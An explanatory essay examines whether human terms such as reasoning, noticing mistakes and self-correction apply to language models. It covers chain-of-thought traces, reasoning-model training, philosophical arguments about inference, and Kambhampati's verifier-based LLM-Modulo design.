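# Whether human cognitive concepts such as reasoning and self-criticism apply to language models

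## Language models and the words borrowed for them

Language models are computer programs that generate text. The people who build, study and use them describe them largely in words first used for humans, saying that a model reasons, thinks, reflects, criticises its own work, notices a mistake and corrects itself. Researchers disagree about whether such descriptions are true, partly because some facts about the programs have not yet been established and partly because people use one word for several claims. Telling those claims apart takes a little knowledge of how the programs work.

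### From next-token prediction to reasoning models

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. It takes in text and returns a probability for every token that could come next. A token is a word, part of a word, a digit or a punctuation mark. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) defines a language model simply as a model that estimates the probability distribution over text.

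The program produces a sentence by picking a probable token, adding it to the end of the text and running the same function on the longer text. Each run computes p(xₜ | xₜ₋L, …, xₜ₋₁), the probability of the next token xₜ given the L tokens before it, where L is the maximum number of tokens the model can take in. In an example from Højer (2025), *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, "sat" is the most probable token after "The cat", and the program always picks the most probable token. The prompts "The cat" and "The cat sat" then lead to the same text, because the next token doesn't depend on whether the model or a person wrote "sat".

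Developers set the parameters by running the network over an enormous quantity of text and repeatedly adjusting them to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. The result is a base model. Given the question "A shirt costs $20 after a 20% discount. What did it cost before?", a base model might continue with an answer or with a second exercise about a pair of shoes, since worksheets contain both. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, name the two stages of further training that now usually follow. Instruction fine-tuning uses examples of requests with suitable replies, and preference alignment raises the probability of the kind of reply that people prefer. These stages turn the base model into an assistant, which will nearly always reply to the question about the shirt, though it still produces the reply one token at a time.

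Suppose an assistant is asked for the original price of an item that costs $20 after a 20% discount. It may give only a figure, or it may first write some working, such as "20 × 1.2 = 24. Wait, the discount is taken off the original price, so 20 / 0.8 = 25." The answer, $25, is correct, because 20% off $25 leaves $20, whereas 20% off $24 leaves $19.20. The text before the answer is called a "chain of thought", "thinking tokens" or a "reasoning trace", among other names. Kambhampati and colleagues prefer "derivational trace" as a neutral term. "Trace" alone is shorter and also avoids implying that the text is thought. A trace is different from the tidied summary that some companies show their customers instead.

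Writing a trace could help for a fairly mechanical reason. A model that answers at once has to get from the question to "25" in very few runs of the network. With a trace, every extra token brings another run, and intermediate results stay in the text, where later runs can use them. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) trained models to write out the intermediate steps of tasks such as long addition in what they called a "scratchpad". The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the scratchpad as a working memory. Wrong results stay in this memory too. The model cannot erase the "24", so the network computes every later token from a text that contains it.

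"Reasoning model" is the industry's name for a language model with additional training to write a long trace before it answers. Kambhampati and colleagues explain this training using R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The developers collect problems whose answers a program can check. For each problem, the model generates several traces, each ending in an answer, and the program (an external verifier) marks the answers right or wrong. Reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward, then changes the model's parameters to make traces ending in right answers more probable and the others less probable.

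For the shirt problem, the verifier would typically check only whether the final answer is 25. A sound derivation would get the same reward as two mistakes that cancel out, or a page of irrelevant words followed by the right number. If traces containing "Wait" and a second attempt reached 25 more often than traces without them, training would make "Wait" more common, whether or not anything inside the model had detected a mistake. The model may also have picked up the habit from the many examples of human working in its training text. Developers sometimes intervene to make traces more readable, too. Kambhampati and colleagues recount that DeepSeek first trained a version by reinforcement learning alone, then used additional data and filtering for the released R1 to curb a tendency to mix English and Chinese in the traces. Traces therefore resemble a person's notes partly because developers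 chose to make them that way.

### What "reasoned", "noticed" and "corrected itself" would claim

Most people who read the trace about the shirt would say that the model corrected itself. In the weakest sense it did, since it wrote a wrong figure and then a right one with no outside information in between. But people usually also mean that the model changed the figure because the first one was wrong, and the text alone cannot establish that. There may not even have been a mistaken conclusion to correct. If the network would have answered 25 whatever the first line contained, then "24" was only text, not a result on which the answer depended.

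Saying that the model noticed its mistake claims more, namely that some state inside the network registered that 24 was wrong and that this state led to the word "Wait". Alternatively, "Wait" may simply be a likely token after a hasty calculation in this kind of text. Kambhampati and colleagues make this objection to DeepSeek's report of an "aha moment" in its model's traces. They argue that a person says "aha" to mark a sudden change of mind, while the model's next run differs from the last only in having one more token to work from. They seem right about what carries over from one token to the next, but their argument does not settle what happened within the run that produced the token. A network could in principle compute that a figure is wrong and output "Wait" as a result.

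Saying that the model "reasoned" is a claim about how its steps are connected. The word naturally means that the model divided by 0.8 because the discount comes off the original price, and that it got 25 because of the division. But people also use the word to claim much less than this, and sometimes more.

In its least demanding sense, "reasoning" is a label for an output format. A model "reasons" whenever it writes a trace before its answer, even if the trace is gibberish. Højer argues that the research literature has drifted towards this use, so that the word now describes the form of the output rather than any logical process. The label is harmless, but a buyer or reader learns very little from it.

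In the performance sense, a system reasons if it reliably solves problems that people solve by reasoning. Solving the shirt puzzle once is almost no evidence of this, because the puzzle is old and the training text may well contain it and its answer. Better evidence would come from correct answers about a coat that costs $51 after 15% off, a price that includes tax, or the same shirt with an irrelevant sentence about its colour. Steady accuracy across such changes would suggest that the system reasons in this sense, while a sharp fall when only the numbers or the colour had changed would count against it. How the system gets its answers does not matter here, so a chess program that wins by searching millions of positions passes the equivalent test for chess.

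In the process sense, a system reasons if it reaches its answers through intermediate states that support one another as premises support a conclusion. Researchers can test for this by changing the 0.8 in the trace to 0.5 and letting the model continue. If the answer changes to 40, the model was using the figure as a premise. If the answer stays at 25, the model may not have been using the written division, although a model that had detected the change would also answer 25. Even a model that doesn't use its written trace could reason in this sense, because the supporting states could be inside the network, where researchers can find them only by measurement.

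The trace must also do more than make the right answer more likely. Kambhampati and colleagues ask whether the prompt and the trace lead to the solution in some logical way or merely shift the probabilities of the next token. A row of padding that raised the chance of "25" would affect the answer without supporting it. A wrong answer is weaker evidence against the process sense than it seems, because a pupil who sets out the right division and then writes 26 has still reasoned, despite the slip.

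In the full sense, a system reasons if it does what a person does, which includes grasping that the premises support the conclusion. The model that solved the puzzle would show evidence of this if it could also explain why adding 20% doesn't undo a 20% discount, find the same mistake in someone else's working, and withdraw its answer on learning that the shop calculates discounts differently. Accepting, a moment later, an argument for $24 that contained nothing new would be evidence against it. Some philosophers would deny that any list of behaviours could be sufficient for reasoning in this sense.

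"Noticed" and "corrected itself" can likewise each mean several things. A model might reliably turn wrong answers into right ones without any internal state that registers the error, and it might have such a state without understanding that it was wrong.

### How the words arrived

The worry about such vocabulary is older than language models. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, the computer scientist McDermott (1976) criticized programmers in his field for using "wishful mnemonics", names such as UNDERSTAND or GOAL for parts of their programs. Researchers who name a program's main loop UNDERSTAND assume what they need to show. McDermott's remedy was to name the loop G0034 and then see whether the researcher could convince anyone that it carried out some part of understanding. He left open whether a program could do this, writing that the researcher begs the question "until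 proven innocent".

*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, applied the warning to the following decades. In one of her examples, a lead researcher on AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, described a point in a match at which the program "thought it would win". Mitchell argues that such phrases can mislead the public and unconsciously shape how experts think about their own systems, even if the experts mean them only as shorthand.

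In 2021, Nye and colleagues gave the intermediate text a plain name, "scratchpad". Within a few months, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced the term "chain of thought" in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They placed a few worked examples before a question, such as a sum about tennis balls with its steps written out, and the models then wrote steps of their own. The researchers conceded that this text could be called a solution. They chose "chain of thought" to convey that it mimics a step-by-step thought process, and because solutions and explanations typically come after the answer. Although they wrote in the title that the method elicits reasoning, in the discussion they left open whether the network is actually "reasoning", a word they put in quotation marks.

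Kojima and colleagues then did without the worked examples. They added the sentence "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write, and fed the result back with a second prompt that asked for the answer. On one set of arithmetic problems, this raised a model's accuracy from 17.7% to 78.7%, which helps explain why the names stuck. The instruction to think was part of the input, and the experiment measured the share of right answers. The result therefore supports the title's phrase "zero-shot reasoners" in the performance sense and for those tasks.

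By September 2024, "reasoning" had become a product label. OpenAI's *A new series of reasoning models for solving hard problems* (2024) introduced o1 as the first of a series of models that would "spend more time thinking before they respond", much as a person would. Fortune (2024) described the same design as spending more time "computing the answer", so little of the factual content depended on the word "thinking". OpenAI's companion post, *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, said that through reinforcement learning o1 "learns to recognize and correct its mistakes", which applies the language of self-criticism to a commercial system without qualification. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the programmer Willison disliked "reasoning" because it lacks a robust definition, but he accepted it because OpenAI had committed to the term and he thought it was adequate. Many others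 seem to have accepted it on similar terms. The question that Wei and colleagues had left open remained unanswered.

### Why the dispute is live in 2026

In May 2026 a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* discusses this success alongside a growing body of research that casts doubt on whether the model's reasoning traces explain it. In an interview with the magazine, Mitchell accepts that the method improves accuracy, but says that the text in the traces does not necessarily reflect what happens inside the model and that one can remove much of it without loss.

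Kambhampati does not dispute the successes either. His working hypothesis is that the models perform "approximate retrieval", in which they recombine patterns from the training text and the trace makes a good recombination more likely. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI holds that the model reasons as a human would, and says that a well-known negative result from researchers at Apple reflected a training quirk in now-obsolete models. The two men agree about how well the models perform but disagree about how the models do it, so both can cite the same mathematical proof.

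Outsiders cannot easily decide between them. According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish the raw traces of their reasoning models, and what OpenAI released for the unit distance proof was a rewritten summary. Critics therefore do much of their work on smaller, openly available models, and every researcher the magazine spoke to granted that negative findings might not carry over to the newest systems. This may matter little for a proof or a piece of code, since someone can check the result. Mitchell is concerned about questions whose answers cannot be checked this way, because users may have little besides the model's written reasons to help them decide whether to trust an answer.

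## Arguments about what the word reasoning requires

Some philosophers and computer scientists think they can settle much of the dispute without experiments, using only the meaning of "reasoning" and a few uncontested facts about language models. Most of them conclude that the word does not apply, but they disagree about what the models lack.

### The bare model and its beliefs

According to Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, someone who types "The first person to walk on the Moon was" into a language model is really asking which words are likely to come next, given the statistics of human text, rather than asking about the Moon. "Neil Armstrong" is a good answer to that question, just as "little star" is after "Twinkle twinkle".

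Shanahan argues from this that the bare model, meaning the network without any program around it, has no beliefs. It may know that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is", but that isn't the same as knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. Completing "Twinkle, twinkle" with "little", for example, doesn't require knowing any fact that the words state. He also appeals to the ordinary use of "believes". People apply the word to creatures that can check what they say by looking, asking others or reading a book, and that change their minds based on what they find. Neither a bare model nor a simple chatbot can do any of this. People might say that Wikipedia "knew" where Burundi was, but only as a figure of speech.

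Shanahan does not conclude that language models cannot reason, although this would follow if they lack beliefs and reasoning means moving from some beliefs to others. He finds the question about reasoning harder to settle, because logic does not depend on subject matter. If all squirgles are splonky and Gilfred is a squirgle, then Gilfred is splonky, whatever those words mean, so a lack of contact with the world is no obstacle to reasoning. He worries instead that a model produces valid arguments by mimicking those in its training text or prompt. A theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions by fixed logical rules, deserves trust because its computational steps mirror the steps of the argument. He thinks researchers would have to examine a language model's internal workings and find a mechanism of that kind before trusting it in the same way. This standard concerns reasoning in the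 process sense, and only measurement could show whether a model meets it.

The argument about belief also has less force against newer systems, as Shanahan seems to accept. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) rejected the view, which some readers had attributed to him, that a chatbot is "just" a next-token predictor. He said he was discussing when a word is appropriate, not what models ultimately are, and that "belief" needs fewer caveats as developers add images, web access, code execution and eventually a body. His model case of belief is a person who walks over to a pot, sees whether it is full of water and reports back. An assistant that runs code, reads the error message and changes its answer comes at least a little closer to that case.

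One of his claims from 2022 seems too strong even for a bare model, namely that its internal mechanisms cannot in themselves be sensitive to the truth of the text it predicts. Worked sums in the training text are more often right than wrong, so a network that distinguished true sums from false ones might well predict better. Whether any network does so is an empirical question.

### Højer's argument from Markov kernels

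Højer objects on grounds of logical consistency. Set out as premises and a conclusion, his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To reason is to think about something logically and systematically.
2. A language model is a Markov kernel of finite order, fitted to the statistics of its training text.
3. Nothing in such a kernel guarantees that its outputs obey logic. Where they do, they reproduce regularities in the text.
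4. So language models do not reason.

A process has the Markov property if the probabilities of what comes next depend only on its present state, not on how it got there. A Markov kernel is a rule that gives those probabilities for every possible state. For a language model, the state is the most recent text, up to L tokens, and "order L" means that earlier tokens don't affect the next one.

Højer also proposes two measures of how nearly a model follows logic. He writes κ(y | x) for the probability that the model gives to the continuation y after the text x. Let x be "If it rained, the streets are wet. It rained. So the streets are". By modus ponens, the rule that leads from "if p then q" and "p" to "q", the next token should be "wet". Swapping the two premises makes no logical difference, but a model's probabilities might still change a little. These figures are invented:

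| Next token | Original order | Premises swapped |
|---|---|---|
| wet | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| dry | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| anything else | 0.01 | 0.03 |

Transformation invariance is about how much the probabilities change when the wording changes but the logic does not. Højer measures this with the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. Here, counting "anything else" as one token, the distance is ½ × (0.06 + 0.04 + 0.02) = 0.06. A model is approximately invariant if this distance stays below a small number ε for every transformation in a chosen set.

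Inferential invariance concerns whether the model draws the conclusion at all. It requires κ(y | x) ≥ 1 − δ for every text x and conclusion y that the rule connects, including transformed versions. δ could be as low as 0.04 with the premises in their original order, but swapping them raises that minimum to 0.10. Ideally, both ε and δ would be zero.

Neither measure quite captures logic, though. A model that always wrote "wet" after "the streets are" would score perfectly on this example. To detect this, a researcher would have to change the second premise to "It did not rain", from which nothing follows about the streets, and check whether the probability of "wet" falls. Renaming the terms causes the opposite problem. "If Gilfred is a squirgle, Gilfred is splonky. Gilfred is a squirgle. So Gilfred is" has the same logical form as the sentence about rain, but the correct next word is "splonky".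 An ideal logician's probabilities would therefore move by the maximum distance, 1, and the logician would fail the test. Researchers could fix this by translating the words back before comparing the probabilities, which would be worthwhile because unfamiliar words are a good way to separate logic from memory.

A more serious difficulty is that the Markov description applies too broadly. Any computer with finite memory, running without new input, is also a Markov process if its state is defined as the entire contents of its memory, because the next state depends only on the present one. Usually a single next state has probability 1. This is true even of a laptop running a theorem prover, which works logically and systematically. Being a Markov kernel therefore cannot be what stops a language model from reasoning.

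The description also doesn't specify how the network calculates its probabilities. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a context of only 1,000, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible contexts, far too many to store in a table, so the network has to calculate the probabilities. It might do so by crudely matching phrases or by carrying out modus ponens. Højer nearly concedes this when he writes that nobody knows whether language models can, in principle, enforce logical structure, though he cites evidence that they cannot.

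The argument then depends on the missing guarantee. A theorem prover has one and a language model does not, but people do not have one either. Højer cites the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman for the principle that irrelevant changes do not affect a rational decision-maker, and they are famous for showing how often people violate it. If reasoning required a guarantee, people would not be able to reason. If a low error rate is enough, the values of ε and δ matter, and the argument becomes an experimental one about the performance sense. Højer is still right to warn that a valid-looking argument from a language model lacks the assurance that a theorem prover's would have.

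Højer recommends replacing "reasoning" with "inference", which means generalising from a sample in statistics and roughly means prediction in machine learning. The change might help among statisticians, but many philosophers use "inference" for what he says the models do not do.

### What the training objective leaves open

Højer and Shanahan both rely to some extent on an argument about how models learn. The argument is that training rewards a network only for predicting the next token, that a network trained this way learns only the statistics of words, and that such statistics are not reasoning.

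Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, reply that a simple objective need not produce simple processing. Evolution in effect selects for survival and reproduction, yet it has produced animals that defend territories and form social bonds. The comparison shows only that prediction could lead to something more complicated, not that it has, but this is enough to block the argument. Two networks could learn to continue sums in different ways, one by storing every sum in its training text and the other by learning a general method of adding. They would have the same objective and might do equally well on the training text, so nobody could tell them apart from the objective alone.

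Shanahan gives a further reason in a thought experiment. He imagines training a network from scratch using only human ratings, starting from random strings and using an astronomical number of raters. He supposes that it would eventually have much the same abilities as a network trained on text, and concludes that what the finished network is like matters more than how it was produced. This seems right, and it applies equally to reasoning models. Knowing whether a network was rewarded for likely tokens or for correct answers does not settle whether it reasons.

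### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

The philosopher Paul Boghossian sets a more demanding condition, though he did not devise it with language models in mind. In *What is inference?* (2012), he considers someone who remembers that it rained, knows that the streets are wet if it rained, and concludes that the streets are wet. He asks what makes this an inference and not just one thought following another.

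One thought can cause another without being the thinker's reason for it. Boghossian gives the example of a depressed person in whom the thought "I am having so much fun" regularly causes the thought that there is so much suffering in the world. He concludes that an inference must meet what he calls the Taking Condition: the thinker must take the premises to support the conclusion and draw the conclusion because of this. Someone who adds that language models never take premises to support a conclusion can argue that they never infer. The philosopher Philip Pettit, whom Boghossian quotes, argued similarly that robots cannot reason because they cannot ask themselves whether one proposition is consistent with another and then let the answer guide them. A language model will readily write an answer to such a question, so a defender of Pettit's argument would now have to show that the answer does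 not guide what the model concludes.

Whether a model takes premises to support a conclusion depends on what "taking" is. If it is a belief about premises and conclusions, the condition seems to exclude children. Boghossian imagines a boy playing hide-and-seek who sees his friend's bicycle against a tree and decides that the friend must be hiding elsewhere. The boy is surely reasoning, but he may have no concept of a premise. Requiring such a belief could also lead to a regress, as Lewis Carroll pointed out in 1895. If the belief that the premises support the conclusion is a further premise, the thinker needs another belief about the enlarged set of premises, and so on without end.

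Philosophers have responded to these problems in different ways. Wright (2012) thinks the taking condition should be dropped. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, argues that the condition cannot account for all the knowledge people ordinarily gain by inference, and that we can understand what inference is without it. *Inference and the taking condition* (2018) tries to save it by treating taking as an aspect of believing rather than as an extra belief. Because philosophers disagree this much about whether human inference requires the condition, it is an uncertain basis for judging whether machines reason.

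Boghossian (2018), in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, leaves out "machine inferences" because people hold only a machine's designers, builders or users responsible for its reasoning, not the machine itself. He says openly that he is stipulating the notion of inference that matters for judging how rational a thinker is. He also allows that moves between states on the basis of their content may account for what people call inference in animals and machines. His argument therefore concerns only the full sense of "reasoning", not the process sense. It isn't quite conclusive even for the full sense, because he holds that in quick, everyday inferences people take their premises to support the conclusion only tacitly. He would need to say what counts as tacitly taking premises to support a conclusion before anyone could be sure that a network doesn't do it.

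### Inference as a matter of function

Functionalists hold that a mental process is what it is because of what it does within a system, whatever the system is made of. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Inferential Transitions*, give an account of human inference in this spirit. A move from state A to state B is what they call a "bare inferential transition" if it meets three conditions:

- A and B have parts that combine as words do in a sentence.
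- The system has a built-in rule by which anything with A's structure leads to something with B's structure.
- No outside factor is responsible for the move.

The thinker only has to be disposed to follow the rule whenever nothing goes wrong. It does not have to believe the rule or even represent it, so Carroll's regress never starts.

The account also distinguishes the inference about rain from the depressive's gloomy thought. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum point out that evidence changes inferences but not associations. A person who learns that bananas are really red will stop inferring that something is yellow because it is a banana. If the person merely associates bananas with yellow, the link will weaken only after they repeatedly encounter one without the other.

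If bare inferential transitions count as reasoning and language models make them, then language models reason. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum do not argue that models make them. Doing so requires representations with the right structure and a built-in rule, and neither is easy to establish. The sentences in a trace have the right structure, but it is less clear whether the numbers inside the network do. It is also not obvious how to identify a built-in rule from behaviour. A model that gets 95% of modus ponens problems right may have the rule and occasionally malfunction, or it may lack the rule and rely on many useful associations. To tell which, researchers would have to find out what produces the errors.

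### The argument from awareness

Lowe, in *Why we should be talking about zombie reasoning*, thinks that no discovery about an AI system's structure could show that it reasons. She argues that reasoning, as people ordinarily understand it, requires self-aware deliberation and that AI systems have no inner awareness, so they only produce the kind of output a reasoner would. She calls this "zombie reasoning", after the imaginary beings in philosophy that behave just like people but experience nothing.

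Lowe supports the claim about reasoning with a thought experiment in which an evil scientist switches off someone's self-awareness for five minutes and manipulates their brain into producing a neat set of conclusions. Few people would say that the victim had reasoned. But the scientist both removes the awareness and steers the brain. A better test would remove only the awareness and let the brain get from the premises to the conclusion by itself. It is much less obvious whether the victim would have reasoned in that case.

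Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum describe an experiment by Reverberi and colleagues in which something like this happens. Participants saw a statement of the form "if p then q" for 2.5 seconds and then p for a twentieth of a second, too briefly to notice it. Flashing p primed them for the conclusion q, but flashing q did not prime them for p, as it should have if the two were merely associated. The participants seem to have applied modus ponens to a premise they were unaware of. Lowe could reply that this was zombie reasoning in humans, since she already says something similar about people who drive without paying attention. That reply would be consistent, but it would make zombie reasoning a normal part of human thought.

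Lowe's other premise, that AI systems have no awareness, may well be true, but she does little to defend it beyond assuming that most people don't think AI is alive. A reader objects in a comment below the essay that nobody can observe another person's awareness, yet people can correctly tell from others' behavior that they are reasoning. This is a good objection to using awareness as the everyday test for the word "reasoning", though reasoning might still depend on something that nobody can observe. Lowe is also concerned that someone who reasons about whether to kill and then kills can be blamed in a way that an unreasoning thing cannot, and that using the word loosely could obscure this difference. The same reader suggests calling what she has in mind "conscious reasoning", which would preserve the distinction without denying the word "reasoning" to everything else.

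### Treating the model as if it reasoned

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described a much more permissive way of using such words. In the intentional stance, as Shanahan quotes him, one interprets an entity's behaviour by treating it "as if it were a rational agent". By this argument, people may call a language model a reasoner because doing so helps them predict and explain its behaviour. For example, a user who assumes that an assistant can reason about discounts will expect it to say that a coat costing $51 after 15% off was originally $60. The user will usually be right, without knowing anything about the network's parameters.

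Shanahan considers it harmless to describe software in human mental terms, as long as everyone remembers that this is shorthand. People say that a phone "thinks" it is in the car park, but they don't try to make ordinary software work better by encouraging it. With language models it is easier to forget that the wording is shorthand, because telling a model to think step by step can improve its answers.

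The stance is also useful only to the extent that its predictions are accurate. If an irrelevant remark about the colour of the coat changed the model's answer, treating the model as a rational agent would have misled the user. The argument therefore supports "reasoning" in the performance sense, but only to the extent that the model performs well, and it does not show how the model reaches its answers. Some would say that anything reliably predictable in this way has beliefs. They disagree with Boghossian about what minds are in general, and discoveries about language models are unlikely to resolve that disagreement.

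### Human standards and unfair comparisons

In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) argue that researchers afraid of treating models as too human have made the opposite mistake. They distinguish performance, how well a system does on a task, from competence, its computational capacity to do well under ideal conditions. For example, a nervous student may fail an exam despite knowing the material. They observe that researchers readily say a model did well without being competent, but seldom consider that a competent model might do badly.

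One of their examples is a study by Lakretz and colleagues, which found that people beat language models at matching verbs to subjects in sentences with several nested clauses. Lampinen then noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, whereas the models had received no preparation. Given a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better, so the original comparison had partly measured familiarity with the task.

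This kind of defence could excuse any failure, since one can always blame some obstacle. Millière and Rathkopf therefore require evidence that the obstacle lowers performance and that overcoming it is not part of the ability in question. Lampinen's prompts meet this requirement. If no change to the conditions improved performance, the charge of unfairness would be much weaker.

They also argue against the assumption that a model lacks real competence if it solves a problem differently from a human. They compare a network that has memorised a huge table of sums with one that has learned a general method of addition unlike the human one. The memorising network cannot add in any interesting sense, because it fails on new sums, but the other can. This seems correct for the performance sense, and also for the process sense if the steps of the unfamiliar method support one another. The argument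 does not address the full sense or show which of the two networks a real language model resembles.

Models are often judged more strictly than people. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) uses Cameron Buckner's term "anthropofabulation" for the habit of judging nonhuman performance against an inflated picture of human competence. For example, a researcher might demand near-perfect grammar from a network but dismiss a person's slips as irrelevant. Højer's demand for guaranteed consistency seems to be another example, if he means it as a requirement for reasoning rather than for reliability.

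### Disagreements that facts would not end

When people ask whether a system "really" has some mental property, Shanahan suggests asking whether they would still want to use the word once they had learned more about how the system works. Suppose everyone had a complete account of how a model found that the $20 shirt originally cost $25, and the account showed the model applying a general rule about discounts without being aware of doing so. Lowe would still refuse to call this reasoning, while a functionalist would accept the word. They would agree about everything that had happened in the model and disagree only about the word and what should follow from using it, such as blame. Boghossian's disagreement with the functionalists is similar, since he wants a notion for judging thinkers and they want one for psychology.

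Højer's case is different because the account would contradict his claim that the model had only reproduced regularities in its training text. An account showing that the model had pieced together partly memorized shopping exercises would instead count against the view that it had a general method. The dispute between Kambhampati and Bubeck is largely of this kind, although Bubeck's claim that the model reasons as a human would might also include the grasp of the premises that Boghossian cares about.

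## The case for treating language models as an external memory

Kambhampati denies that language models reason, but he also has a proposal about what they are and how people should use them. In a 2024 position paper, he and his colleagues describe them as "giant external non-veridical memories" that can support the thinking of a person or another program.

"External" means that the memory is outside its user, like a notebook. "Non-veridical" means that a language model's output may be false. The output may not even match anything in the training text. A notebook with a wrong phone number still returns the number someone wrote down, whereas a language model can produce a number that nobody ever wrote. Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, compares this memory to an external System 1, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's term for fast, intuitive thinking. He thinks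 that System 2, or slow, deliberate thinking, has to come from somewhere else.

### Retrieval without a record

Suppose a coat costs $51 after a 15% discount, and someone wants to know its original price. A database of solved exercises would return the stored answer if it contained this exact exercise, and nothing otherwise. A program with the right rule would divide 51 by 0.85 to get $60, and would work equally well for any other coat. According to Kambhampati, a language model instead puts together a continuation, word by word, from patterns in many similar texts, which he calls approximate retrieval. The result might be "51 / 0.85 = 60", but it might also be "51 × 1.15 = 58.65", because the training text probably contains that common mistake too.

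Kambhampati thinks language models are inventive and make errors for the same reason: they reconstruct text instead of copying it. This lets a model respond to an exercise that nobody has set before, but it also means the model can't be relied on to reproduce a text it was trained on.

Kambhampati argues that a language model's output comes without a guarantee, partly because of how long the model runs. It takes about the same time to produce each token, so a yes-or-no answer about whether a statement follows from some axioms takes no longer for a hard problem than for an easy one. In first-order logic, no fixed amount of computation is enough to settle that question for every statement. A program can eventually confirm any statement that follows, but it may run forever on one that does not. Kambhampati and colleagues conclude that a system that spends constant time on each token cannot be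 doing principled reasoning on its own.

This shows less than they suggest. A fixed amount of computation is more than enough to work out the price of a coat, and a model can spend more computation on harder problems by writing a trace. They respond that asking for a trace changes the original prompt. It does, but the model still does the extra computation.

Proponents of this view also argue that a model cannot make up for the lack of a guarantee that its answers are correct by checking them itself. Checking a solution is often easier than finding one, as with a sudoku, but this only helps a system that actually does the check. If a model retrieves its verdict in the same way as it retrieved its answer, the verdict might be wrong too. This argument assumes that models work by approximate retrieval, so it can't be evidence that they do. The evidence has to come from experiments, and Kambhampati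 cites two from his own laboratory in which models were poor at checking.

### LLM-Modulo and a problem with three blocks

Kambhampati and colleagues therefore leave the checking to other programs, in a design they call LLM-Modulo. It works as a loop:

1. A user describes the problem, perhaps with the language model's help in filling in missing details.
2. The model writes a candidate plan.
3. The model, or another program, translates the plan into whatever notation the verifiers need.
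4. Several verifiers, or "critics", test the plan. Hard critics check correctness, such as whether each action is possible. Soft critics assess matters such as style, and may themselves be language models.
5. If all the hard critics accept the plan, the system can return it to the user. Otherwise a controller program combines the complaints into a new prompt and the loop goes back to step 2.

A critic may return only "No, try again", or it may list one fault or all of them. Some critics can also suggest a repair.

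A small example shows how this works. Block C is on top of block A, while A and B are on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, give the usual rules. A hand holds one block at a time. To lift a block, the hand must be empty and the block must be clear, meaning that nothing is on top of it. The hand can put a block on the table or stack it on another clear block. Suppose that the model proposes these two plans in successive rounds:

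| Step | First plan | Verifier's result | Second plan | Verifier's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack C from A | possible | Unstack C from A | possible |
| 2 | Put C on the table | possible | Put C on the table | possible |
| 3 | Pick up A | possible | Pick up B | possible |
| 4 | Stack A on B | possible | Stack B on C | possible |
| 5 | Pick up B | impossible, A is on B | Pick up A | possible |
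| 6 | Stack B on C | not reached | Stack A on B | possible, goal reached |

The first four steps of the failed plan put A onto B, and the last two would normally put B onto C. They fail together because B can't be moved while A is on top of it. The verifier tracks the position of every block, so it finds the problem at step 5. The controller then adds a line such as "Step 5 fails because A is on top of B" to the prompt. The second plan passes and the loop ends.

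Kambhampati thinks that many people who make claims about planning overlook failures like this one. A model may be able to produce the standard recipes for a task without being able to fit them together. Someone who asks for a wedding plan and only reads it won't discover that two of its parts conflict.

In the second round, the model may have used the feedback to find the fault, or it may just have produced another likely plan. The loop works either way, so its success is not evidence that the model understood the mistake.

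The verifiers make the system sound, meaning every plan it returns is correct. Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) tested the design on four kinds of scheduling problem in *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* and emphasised this guarantee, which prompting alone cannot give. But the guarantee depends on how well the verifier's rules describe the world. If the rules failed to mention that B was glued to the table, the second plan would still pass. Kambhampati and colleagues propose having human experts write such rules with a language model's help. The experts would then need to catch any mistakes the model introduces.

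A sound loop can also fail to find a plan. In tests on stacking problems, GPT-4 solved roughly 30% in a single attempt and 82% within 15 rounds with a verifier called VAL. If each attempt had an independent 30% chance of success, 15 attempts would have solved 1 − 0.7¹⁵, or 99.5%, of the problems. The shortfall suggests that the model kept producing bad candidates on some problems. When the actions and objects were renamed, the loop solved only about 10%, because it can choose only among the plans that the model proposes. A better model should therefore help. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) found some evidence of this with OpenAI's early reasoning models, which seemed to produce better candidates and benefit more from feedback.

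A person could do the checking instead, but Kambhampati warns about the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's unintended cues. If a user knows the right plan and keeps objecting until the model produces it, the user has done the important work of telling right plans from wrong ones.

A conventional planning program can solve block-stacking problems without a language model, and Kambhampati and colleagues acknowledge that such programs can use orders of magnitude less computation wherever they apply. They see more use for LLM-Modulo on problems that are difficult to express in a planner's notation, such as arranging a trip around someone's budget and tastes.

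In their later paper on traces, Kambhampati and colleagues describe the training of reasoning models as much the same loop moved to an earlier stage, which improves the model's first candidates. But the guarantee no longer holds when a user asks a question, unless someone adds a verifier again at that stage.

### Models as cultural technologies

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) reach a similar view by thinking about society. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, they compare language models to writing, print and libraries, which give people access to what others have learned. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants.

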